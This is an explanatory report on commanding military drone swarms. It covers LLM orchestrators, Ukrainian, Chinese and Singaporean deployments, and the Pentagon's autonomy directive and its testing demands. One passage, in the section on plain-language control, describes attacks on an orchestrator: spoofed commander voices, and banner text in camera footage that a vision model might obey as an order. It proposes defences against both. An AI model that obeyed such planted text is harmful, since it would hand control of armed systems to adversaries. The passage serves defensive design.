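Smaller studies suggest limits on what language models should control. In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), two scouts had to find targets and two carriers had to transport them together. A language model that planned during the mission gave sensible search orders but could not synchronize the carriers, and it failed at the joint transport every time. More time would not have helped, so this kind of close coordination belongs in the swarm's own software.

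*Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates that fell from 100 to 93 to 87 per cent as missions became harder, but only after an expert's template had put the user's description into a standard form. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) describes a system that reassigns tasks when something goes wrong, and covers 22 scenarios, from beach cleaning to fire rescue. The system does not yet work out which part of a mission to give up when the whole is no longer possible, so the commander would have to decide if, for example, half the harbour drones failed.

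Most of these experiments used weaker models than the best available in late 2026, so current systems would probably make fewer planning mistakes. However, they would still need the commander to clarify ambiguous orders.

### Is plain language worth it?

In arguing for plain language, General Donovan says commanders already state the effect they want, the limits, the timing and the priorities, and should not have to do it "by clicking through menus". *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) similarly argues that turning an intention into detailed commands adds to the operator's workload in rescue work. Voice also helps in the field, Breaking Defense notes, because soldiers would rather keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings than type.

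In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator writes that the houses need checking because one may be on fire, and the software plans a mission for up to five drones and returns pictures of what they find. The study had no human participants, so any benefit to operators is untested. The Peking University team did test its system on 18 volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists. The system cut the non-specialists' planning time from 101 seconds to 48. The specialists stepped in more often and ended up with better plans, which suggests that operators still need training to recognize a bad plan, even if they may no longer need to learn the menus.

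Plain language is ambiguous, so human subordinates ask questions or repeat an order back, and an orchestrator can do the same. Armed forces also use fixed phrases, such as DIU's "echelon left", to avoid misunderstandings. But the more an orchestrator depends on such phrases, the more its users have to learn and the closer it comes to being a spoken menu of commands.

False confidence is harder to deal with. A fluent answer sounds as if the software has understood, which makes operators even more tempted to approve a plan without reading it closely. Showing the plan on a map helps, because a missing drone or a route over the hospital is easier to spot there than in a paragraph. DIU asked for touch as well as voice and text, and touch is plainly better for drawing boundaries, because an operator can trace the edge of the harbour with a finger in a few seconds and leave little to interpret.

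Delay is another problem. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* questions whether voice speeds up command or only adds another layer. In the Peking University simulation, the average reaction time per task was 30 seconds. That is acceptable for a night's watch but too slow for avoiding a collision, so units need to handle emergencies themselves, and "stop" should be a button. The software also needs a default for when the model responds late or its answer makes no sense. *SkySim* holds the last commanded positions, which fixed-wing aircraft cannot do.

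Finally, the orchestrator may receive an order that nobody gave. Noise can remove the "not" from "do not enter the harbour", but reading the order back to the commander catches this error. An opponent can also imitate a commander's voice. Digital signatures on messages from approved devices make this deception much harder, because a convincing voice is then not enough.

A subtler risk is that a model that reads pictures might treat text in a drone's camera footage as an instruction, such as a banner that tells all drones to go home. The part of the software that reads reports should therefore have no power to issue orders. These safeguards don't stop someone who has captured an approved device and can unlock it, so an order that removes a limit, such as the zone around the hospital, should need a second person's approval.

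## Swarm control in Ukraine, China and Singapore

While American companies compete to build the orchestrator, Ukrainian soldiers already use swarm software in combat, usually with three drones at a time. Swarmer, which makes the software, says it has tested it with 25 drones and that the limit is 690. China and Singapore have announced swarms of more than 200 and more than 100 drones respectively, but have published little about how well they worked. These figures are easy to confuse because some are design limits, some are the numbers flown in tests, and some are the numbers soldiers use.

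### Three drones at the front

In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that one Ukrainian drone unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times. In the extract in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, an officer from the unit says he typically used three drones and that others had used up to eight. Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. In a common mission, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. The three form a very small swarm because they decide among themselves which of the two bomb-carrying drones acts and when, and adjust if one runs out of battery.

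Analysts told the newspaper that this was the first known routine use of swarms in combat. Tollast wrote in a RUSI commentary the following year that swarms had not been used "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. Both can be right, because a hundred missions with three drones each add up to 300 flights. That is routine for one unit but tiny for Ukraine, which makes millions more drones a year than America, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America*.

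Swarmer's own totals are much higher. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) gives more than 70,000 operations, and Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) gives more than 100,000 missions. Neither total shows how many missions involved more than one drone. Serhii Kupriienko, the company's chief executive, concedes that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread, so a large share of the missions probably used only one.

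The war's larger drone counts come from attacks other than swarms. Ukrainian operators remotely piloted the 117 drones of Operation Spiderweb, and onboard software took over only if the signal failed, according to Scientific American. Russia launches many drones at once, but Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's electronic warfare chief, told Janes that it had not achieved swarming (Rozouvan, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*).

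### What the crew of three decides

A mission with Swarmer's software takes three people: a planner, a navigator and an operator. According to *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025), the officer said the same mission would need nine people without it. For a typical group of three drones, the software therefore cuts the crew from three people per drone to one. That helps an army short of pilots, but it is still far from one person per hundred drones.

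Kupriienko said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that, besides these three people, each drone needs a team to carry, prepare and check it, and that this limits the scale more than the software does. He also said that someone just out of school can learn the system in half an hour, while experienced pilots take a few hours because they ask more "what if?" questions, which he considers the most valuable kind.

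Accounts differ on what the operator approves. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Journal's report, the operator chooses the area, orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video, and can abort the mission, which keeps a human in the loop. The software then picks a drone based on its distance, battery and remaining load. But in the extract on Slashdot, the operator gives the drones a zone and "the command to engage when it is spotted", which could mean that the operator gives the command before the drones have found a target.

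Kupriienko described something like the second arrangement to Kryzhanivska. Ten drones search a designated area for tanks or jamming equipment and strike what they find, and whoever assigned the task is responsible for making sure no civilians are there. No person would check each target, unlike at the June Crucible, where the commanders did so and rejected civilian pickup trucks.

It may also be hard to stop a swarm in time. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, to make interference harder. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres between two messages. Kupriienko says that a person can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but not when a swarm does. He may mean that nobody can take over individual drones, since the operator can apparently still abort the mission. Either way, the operator is "on the loop" only in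 a weak sense.

At least one Ukrainian test ran without human control. A manufacturer has confirmed that, about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with orders to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers (Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026)). The test was a one-off, and the drones may have acted separately rather than as a swarm.

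### Why the groups stay small

The 690 figure began as a limit on connections. Kryzhanivska wrote in 2025 that 690 units could connect to the system at the same time, and that Swarmer could raise the number if necessary. This limit doesn't measure how well the units would work together. By spring 2026 Kupriienko was saying that one swarm could include up to 690 drones, split into groups by job. That would be a swarm of swarms, but no public account describes one in flight. Swarmer was also preparing a 100-drone test in 2025, but no result appears to be public, so 25 is still the largest tested number on record.

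Radio is one obstacle, both between drones and to the operator. Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about all the others, which for 690 drones would mean 237,705 pairs. Dividing the drones into groups would cut the traffic, but each drone would then no longer know everything about the rest. Drones that use machine learning still generally need some communication with a person, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and RUSI notes that high-definition video can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres unless another vehicle rebroadcasts it. In April 2026 Swarmer announced a partnership to integrate jam-resistant radios from HIMERA, a Ukrainian company.

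AI makes each drone more expensive, as The Gaze notes. The added cost matters most for drones that fly only once, because a drone that returns can spread it over many flights. Swarmer's product is a smartphone-sized device that fits onto any drone, and volunteers in Ukraine build simple attack drones for less than $500, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian drone manufacturers Swarmer and "General Chereshnya" have qualified*. If the device added $250 to a $500 drone, a unit could buy either 20 coordinated drones or 30 plain ones for $15,000. The 20 might still be the better purchase if the unit had only three trained pilots.

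Larger groups are also more likely to lose drones. If each drone has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its area, all the drones in a group of three arrive 73 per cent of the time, but all the drones in a group of 25 arrive only 7 per cent of the time. A swarm of 25 can work without some of its drones, but its software has to handle losses on nearly every mission, while software for three drones can often follow the original plan. Mixing vehicle types makes this harder still, and Kryzhanivska reported in 2025 that developers should begin with drones of one type. Swarmer added ground vehicles to its system about two years ago, but their navigation remains a major problem.

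Many jobs need only a few drones. If three can watch and attack a trench, a fourth or fifth adds little. Air defence needs more, because Russia has sent nearly 1,000 drones in a single day. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade* reports that several Ukrainian companies are developing swarm control for cheap interceptors, which seems a more likely use for a hundred drones than attacking a trench.

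Swarms may still grow. In October 2025 Kupriienko said that one operator could potentially control 20 drones or more, though fewer in practice. By spring 2026 the company had spent six or seven months preparing its software for small attack drones, starting with groups of ten or more. A forecast carried by dev.ua in December 2025 that swarms of hundreds would reach the front in 2026 looks much too optimistic.

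### Swarmer and the Pentagon

An article in dev.ua describes a memorandum between Swarmer and Powerus, an American drone maker that hoped Swarmer's software would give it an advantage in the Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon's competition to buy cheap attack drones. Cushman, in *Powerus teams with Swarmer to add swarming capability to its drones*, quotes the companies' terms from June 2026, under which the work is "exploratory" and neither side has to produce or buy anything. The dev.ua headline nevertheless says that Swarmer qualified for the program, and other headlines have also made it sound like a Pentagon supplier.

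Nineteen companies flew in the programme's second round. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, names neither Powerus nor Swarmer among them. Auterion took part but did not make the leaderboard. The round had categories for long-range strikes and close-quarters fighting, but no separate one for swarms. A company could therefore win a large order without showing that its drones cooperate.

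Swarmer is also connecting its swarm control to SpatialCore, an American software platform, as РБК-Україна's *Досвід українських дронів піде на навчання ШІ для США* reported in July. These partnerships could bring Ukrainian experience to American forces, but no direct Pentagon contract for a Swarmer swarm appears in the public record.

Brett Velicovich, the president of Powerus, told Forbes that every drone needs swarm technology because otherwise there will not be enough pilots.

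### Two hundred drones on Chinese television

On 20 January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones in a test by the military's National University of Defence Technology. Asia Society (2026) summarises the other claims: the system launches many drones quickly, divides tasks among them by algorithm, and switches them between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) also presents the result as the Chinese military's own claim.

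"Controlling" a swarm from one screen typically means supervising a mission, not piloting each aircraft (DroneXL, 2026). As with OFFSET, the soldier's workload would depend on how many drones failed and how often the soldier had to step in, but the published claims include neither figure.

Jamming would be a far better test. DroneXL writes that Russian jamming at first neutralised 90 per cent of Ukrainian drones, and that China seems to be working on algorithms that keep a swarm coordinated when individual links degrade. If these algorithms work, China has solved a problem that everyone else still faces. But foreign reports of CCTV's claims do not include the strength of any jamming or the share of drones that stayed coordinated.

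A second system, Atlas, appeared on CCTV in March. Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) describes a command vehicle, a support vehicle and a launch vehicle that carries 48 fixed-wing drones. One command vehicle can supposedly control up to 96 drones, or two full launchers. At 48 drones per launcher, a swarm of more than 200 would need at least five launchers, and the "one soldier" figure excludes the people needed to drive, load and maintain them.

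Army Recognition values the Atlas demonstration because it covered the whole process, not only the hardware. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes footage in which the system faced three similar-looking targets, picked out the command vehicle and sent drones after it. A random choice would be right one time in three, so a single success is weak evidence. Ten correct choices in a row would be convincing, because chance would produce such a run only about once in 59,000 attempts. A convincing test would also need scenes in which none of the vehicles was a valid target and the system should do nothing.

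China can probably put 200 drones in the air together, given that the Pentagon released 103 from jets in 2016. It is not known how much the Chinese drones coordinated or how they would cope with losses. The Naval Postgraduate School's flight of 50 aircraft in 2015 is more useful to an engineer than either Chinese broadcast, because the team published detailed measurements. China's Jiutian, a ten-tonne "mothership" drone, is meant to release 100 smaller ones, according to Scientific American, but that too is a design figure.

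### Singapore's drones at Exercise Wallaby

Singapore's armed forces tested their largest coordinated drone swarm in autumn 2025 at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland, Australia, during the annual Exercise Wallaby. NextGen Defense reports more than 100 autonomous drones and 560 flying hours. According to The Defense Post's *Singapore Unleashes Largest Coordinated Drone Swarm in ‘Exercise Wallaby’*, more than 200 drones took part across the exercise's phases, and about half flew in coordinated formations. Batam News Asia (2025) reports only "more than 50 coordinated drones" in a series of 17 field trials, possibly because it counted at an earlier stage or included only some of the trials.

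None of these figures shows how many drones flew at once. GBP's *Singapore Showcases Autonomy and Joint-Fires Power at Exercise Wallaby 2025* (2025) makes clear that the 560 hours are a total for the whole exercise. A hundred drones flying together would reach that total in 5 hours 36 minutes, but ten could also reach it in 56 hours, well within the exercise's length of about two months.

The drones made three-dimensional maps, watched areas and detected possible targets automatically. Mapping is fairly easy to share among drones because the ground does not move. Each drone can photograph its own strip, and software can join the pictures later, so a message that arrives ten seconds late does little harm. Following a vehicle from one drone's area to the next would be a much harder test of coordination.

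Some drones also served as airborne 5G relays, which extended Singapore's command network. A relay can reach farther from higher up because its horizon is more distant. Over flat ground, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is roughly 3.6 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. An antenna two metres up has a horizon five kilometres away, so the curve of the Earth blocks the direct path between two such antennas when they are more than about ten kilometres apart. A drone at 100 metres has a horizon 36 kilometres away and could in principle reach a two-metre-high ground antenna 41 kilometres away, though hills and weak transmitters shorten this range. Other units depend on the relay to stay connected, so a second drone has to take over before the first lands to recharge.

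The vehicles included Drone 40 and the larger D155, which can release a smaller drone in flight. Army Recognition calls both swarming drones, but that label does not show whether the D155 commanded the drone it released. If it only carried the smaller drone, it added range but not a level of command.

It is also unclear how many people operated the swarm, because neither of two published personnel figures is specific to the drone crew. Jong (2025), writing in the defence ministry's magazine, gives more than 5,000 personnel and over 500 platforms for the whole exercise. The Star's *Singapore Armed Forces showcase air-land integration at Exercise Wallaby 2025* (2025) reports more than 400 personnel and over 100 engineers at an integrated live firing.

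### Designed, tested and used

| | Swarmer, Ukraine | University test, China | Atlas, China | Wallaby, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for | 690 (company claim) | Not published | 96 per command vehicle (state-media claim) | Not published |
| Units active at once in tests | Up to 25 (company claim) | More than 200 (state-media claim) | Not published | More than 100 flew in formations, or more than 50 by another count; peak not published |
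| Used in combat | Usually 3, up to 8 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Simulated units | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| People needed | Three; preparation teams not counted | One soldier (state-media claim); launch crews not counted | One operator (state-media claim); vehicle crews not counted | Not published for the swarm |
| Levels of command | Operator, swarm | Not published | Not published | Not published |
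| Jamming | Software designed for it; effect on missions not published | Resistance claimed; test conditions not published | None reported | None reported |
| Human interventions | Operator orders strikes; total not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Ukraine's three drones are better evidence for the American goal than China's 200, because soldiers have relied on them repeatedly against an opponent who fights back. They support the claim that swarm software can reduce the number of people needed, but not that one person can direct hundreds of units. Singapore's trial suggests that an ordinary armed force can use large numbers of drones for mapping and relaying, but it does not show how many operators this requires. The Chinese broadcasts are mostly evidence that a rival is pursuing the same ratio of soldiers to drones as the Pentagon.

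The Pentagon could build its large formation from groups that already work in combat. These usually have three drones and a crew of three, so 300 drones would still need 300 people. Groups of 25, the largest that Swarmer says it has tested, would need 12 crews, or 36 people, plus those who prepare the drones. To reduce the number further, one crew would have to direct several groups, and the groups would have to pass tasks to one another without asking the crew each time. None of the three countries has published a test of such an arrangement.

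## Directive 3000.09: testing and human judgment before a large swarm may use force

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, would require the US military to test a swarm of 300 armed units realistically and make sure that people can exercise judgment over its use of force. Some weapons also need approval from senior officials. The policy dates from 2012 and its current version from January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, but no new version appears to be public.

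### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances.

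The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it, even if an operator supervises and can stop it. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks, so a type of vehicle is too broad. A swarm that a commander allows to look for any vehicle of a certain type is therefore an autonomous weapon, however carefully the commander has chosen the area and time.

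Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before troops receive it. They check the design, the test plans or results, the training and the legal review. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage equipment and not people
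- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Lockheed Martin's defensive swarm might qualify for an exemption, depending on what it protected. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so a swarm searching for a missing fishing boat needs no approval under it.

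Experiments don't need senior approval either. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version of the directive, stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not restrict research or prototypes, so the Swarm Forge trials could go ahead without the review. But Swarm Forge is supposed to have swarms ready for operational units within 90 days, and any that select their own targets would then need approval unless they were exempt.

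The Pentagon will not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so the public cannot tell whether any swarm has passed one. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants transparent reviews and limits on waivers. It also points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

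### An overdue update and a smaller testing office

Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also requires an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the 90-day deadline at 3 September. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, doubted in a letter to the Pentagon that this was enough time for adequate analysis. He worried about friendly fire, and about accidents that might lead other countries to restrict American bases or flights. An adversary could try to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon fielded too hastily.

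The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* suggests that the update was still pending in the week of the deadline. Three weeks later, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still described the existing review as the current one in *Winning by the Rules*. The 2023 version is presumably still in force, though the memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some changes could be secret.

Congress may write parts of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require ways for operators to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, records of how the weapons selected targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. The draft would also give the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the job of making sure these weapons work against opponents who adapt, according to the Arms Control Association's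 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

That office has been shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46 people, about half the previous number, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds. Government auditors also found that the office overseeing the Pentagon's use of AI was 70 per cent understaffed, with nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The services and the companies can run more of the tests themselves, but they have an interest in the result.

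### Why 300 units are harder to test than three

Even if each unit has a 99 per cent chance of completing a mission without a fault, all 300 will do so in only about 5 per cent of missions (0.99³⁰⁰). For a swarm of three, the figure is 97 per cent. On average three of the 300 will fail, but a swarm that can lose eight and still finish will succeed in more than 99 missions out of 100.

This tolerance helps in a search, but not when a unit uses force against the wrong object, because the other 299 units cannot undo the mistake. Harmful mistakes have to be very rare in every unit, and it takes a lot of testing to show that they are.

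Suppose testers want to be 95 per cent confident that a unit makes a harmful mistake less than once in 1,000 decisions. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting through n trials without a mistake would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance drops below 5 per cent at 2,995 trials, so the testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If they see one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

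Even then, a rate of one in 1,000 may be far too high for a large swarm. If 300 units each make one such decision, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26 per cent. For only one mission in 1,000 to include a mistake, the rate would have to fall to about one in 300,000 decisions. Demonstrating that rate would take some 900,000 trials without a mistake.

The trials also have to be independent. Flying 300 units together on one sunny afternoon with the same software does not provide 300 independent trials, because every unit could share a fault that appears only in fog, and testers would miss it. Testers could count each mission as one trial, but at two missions a day, 3,000 trials would take more than four years.

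### Faults that appear only in large groups

The directive also calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which means things the group does that no unit does alone. Suppose each drone flies home when it loses contact with a neighbour, and the others lose contact with it as it flies out of range. In a test with three drones, one failure sends the other two home, which looks like sensible caution, but in a chain of 300 the same failure could send home all the other 299.

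Another fault comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the software starts with even odds that an orange object is the missing boat, and each independent sighting multiplies the odds by 1.5. One aircraft sees the object, and others pass on its report without marking it as a copy. If the software treats every copy as a new sighting, its confidence grows as follows:

| Reports received | Calculated odds | Confidence |
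|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 10 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

If the commander has set the alert threshold at 90 per cent, a test with three aircraft will never trigger a false alert in this way, but a test with six or more can, even though only one aircraft has seen anything. Designers can fix this by giving every original picture a number and counting it only once, but they first have to know the problem exists.

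Testers can look for such faults by enlarging the swarm in steps, for instance from 3 units to 10, 30 and 100, but they would still miss a fault that appears only in swarms of 200 or more.

### What simulation can and cannot replace

Simulation is the obvious way to test more cases. Three failed units out of the 300 could be any of 4,455,100 possible sets. A thousand computers that each simulate one mission a minute could test them all in about three days, which no test range could do with real drones.

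But a simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include. Software at the June trial proposed civilian pickup trucks as targets, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of Manson's article on Swarm Forge, gives a likely reason. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it learned to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert. Testing it on simulated trucks based on the same desert pictures would probably not have revealed the problem.

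Live flights therefore also test the simulator. Before a flight with 50 units, it might predict that 5 per cent of messages will be lost. If the flight loses 15 per cent, nobody should rely on the simulator's predictions for 300 units. A correct prediction for 50 units would support those for 300 but not prove them, because radio congestion can get much worse once a channel is nearly full.

### Checks during the mission

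Since testing cannot cover every case, designers can also add runtime checks. A small, separate program compares each command with fixed limits just before the unit carries it out, and replaces any command that would break them.

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres a second towards the forbidden zone around a hospital, and can slow by three metres a second every second. It needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. If the check takes up to a second to respond, the drone could cover another 15 metres, so the check has to intervene at least 52.5 metres from the boundary. The rule is simple enough for engineers to test at nearly every speed and distance, however complicated the rest of the software is.

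The directive also requires a weapon to stop or ask for new instructions if it cannot finish an engagement within the area and time its commander intended. Runtime checks suit this requirement because they can measure position and time and detect when an approval has expired, though they cannot determine whether a truck belongs to a farmer.

Limits on a whole group are harder to enforce, because no unit knows everything the others are doing. Suppose the commander of the 400-unit coastal search allows at most ten close descents an hour. The commander's software could issue ten single-use permits, two for each of the five groups. Even if the network splits, the units cannot exceed ten, because neither side can create new permits. However, one group may run out while another still has unused permits.

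### A new test after every update

After the first full operational test, testers must test any further change to the software to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. They must also look for new "operating states". For a search drone, these states might be searching, following, circling, returning and landing. Five states allow 20 changes from one state to another, and a sixth state adds ten more. Changes to how a weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again.

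Wood and Hamilton argue that software that learns from data makes this schedule very hard to keep. Retraining on recent pictures improves recognition, but even a small change in the data can alter the software's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. At 200 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 15 days, so if developers retrain the software every week, each version will be out of date before its test ends.

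Wood and Hamilton want military lawyers and operational advisers to work inside the companies, so that review runs alongside development. That should catch some problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. But an adviser who helped shape a design is not the best person to judge it, so a strong independent testing office would still be necessary.

A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but the list does not include the number of units. A swarm approved with 20 units could perhaps grow to 300 with the same software and no new review, even though some faults appear only at the larger size. The rules on monitoring might still lead to more tests, but adding size to the list when the Pentagon updates the directive would be safer.

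Reviewers may also overlook the software that coordinates the units if they examine only the vehicles. In a swarm of swarms, a group coordinator can send units to a different place without controlling a weapon itself. CSIS argues that software connecting the steps from detection to attack should count as a weapon system in its own right.

### Is it enough to approve the mission?

In a nested formation, a commander may approve a mission, an area and a time limit, and software at two or three levels then decides which unit does what. People disagree about whether that one approval involves enough human judgment to cover everything the units do afterward, or whether each use of force needs its own approval.

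Horowitz thinks that approving a mission can be enough human judgment over the use of force. The Navy's Phalanx gun, which has defended ships since 1980, has an automatic mode that its operator can turn on when too many threats arrive at once. Horowitz's harder example is a future uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to find and attack enemy bombers. The aircraft would select its own targets, but it would have passed thorough tests, and the commander would be responsible for the decision to use it.

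The Pentagon's statements are less clear. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not contain that phrase, and Horowitz says his office left it out on purpose. An official involved in Swarm Forge described humans as "on the loop", but added that a commander confirms each target, which is what "in the loop" usually means. People currently check the targets in these trials, but the directive does not require them to.

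Horowitz's examples involve one gun or one aircraft in fairly simple surroundings. If 300 units each face one decision every ten minutes, a two-hour mission contains 3,600 decisions, and no commander can foresee them all. The situation may also change after the approval. In a Just Security example, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether it may search for them one by one. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of more than 300 square kilometres that may contain other vehicles.

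UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants international law to ban machines that can take human lives without human control, and calls them politically unacceptable and morally repugnant. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of use, and a human who can supervise and intervene in time. These rules would not necessarily require a person to approve each use of force against a military object, but they could ban a swarm whose behaviour changed unexpectedly as it grew.

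Horowitz replies to demands for "meaningful human control" that many existing guided weapons do not meet that standard, since nobody can correct some missiles after launch. The comparison is fair for a missile fired at one ship a few minutes away, but weaker for a swarm that searches for two hours and may come across things nobody knew were there.

Responsibility is also in dispute. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when a weapon truly makes its own decisions, neither its makers, its commander nor the machine can fairly be blamed. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command. Doing so settles who is accountable, but does not ensure that this person knew enough to make a good decision.

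In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more useful standard, that a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its actions trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. By this standard, approving a mission could be enough, but only if the commander understands how the swarm is likely to behave, which depends on good testing.

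Requiring a separate approval for every use of force also has drawbacks. At the rates assumed for Swarm Forge, 300 units would need about 12 reviewers, who might start approving requests out of habit. A possible compromise is to approve force against a small, identified group of objects for a short time. Suppose the 300 units form 15 swarms of 20, and a commander gives each swarm a separate approval that lasts 15 minutes. Over two hours, the swarms would need 120 approvals, each covering about 30 decisions. If each approval takes two minutes to consider, the total is four hours of work, which would occupy two people for the full two hours without a break. The compromise fits the directive's idea of a specific target group, and would make most sense at sea or in the air, where there are fewer bystanders. On a busy road, each use of force should have its own approval.

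### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. The treaty's expert group was still working on a draft text in 2025. Governments still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, but a growing number want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

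In 2023 Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block agreement. No binding treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, so American commanders must still rely on the existing laws of war and Pentagon policy.

### Three armies on Salisbury Plain

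Allies can agree on limits for a particular exercise without waiting for a treaty. British, Australian and American soldiers tried this in the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026, a three-week trial on Salisbury Plain in England. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) compares the rules for a swarm to orders for a soldier, who has to know what is allowed before acting. The three countries had to agree on these rules but have not published them.

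British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", while US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, Australia's partners use three such phrases.

Numerical limits are easy to combine. If one country keeps its drones 50 metres from houses, another 80 and a third 100, the shared limit can be 100. Rules about approval are harder to combine. Suppose a British swarm needs approval for every close look at an object, and an American swarm needs approval only for the whole area. If the British swarm passes a sighting to the American one, the American swarm must follow the British rule for that sighting. Otherwise, the transfer becomes a way to avoid the rule.

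In the trial, each country's drones sent their information to a national server, which shared it with the other two countries. The countries took turns flying. Operators chose areas to search, and the software divided each area among the drones and sent back pictures. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reports that operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises.

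| | Army Warfighting Experiment 2026 |
|---|---|
| Units active at once | Up to six launched at a time |
| Simulated units | None reported |
| People needed | Not published |
| Levels of command | Operator, swarm; national servers shared data |
| Jamming | None reported |
| Human interventions | Not published |

The teams also retrained their recognition software in the field and exchanged versions. Hing-Wah Kwok, an Australian defence scientist, called this "a real force multiplier". Exchanging versions could also spread a mistake to all three countries in an afternoon, so each country should test a new version before using it, even if an ally has already done so. Next year's experiment is to combine real and virtual drones to approach the size of swarm an army might use in combat.
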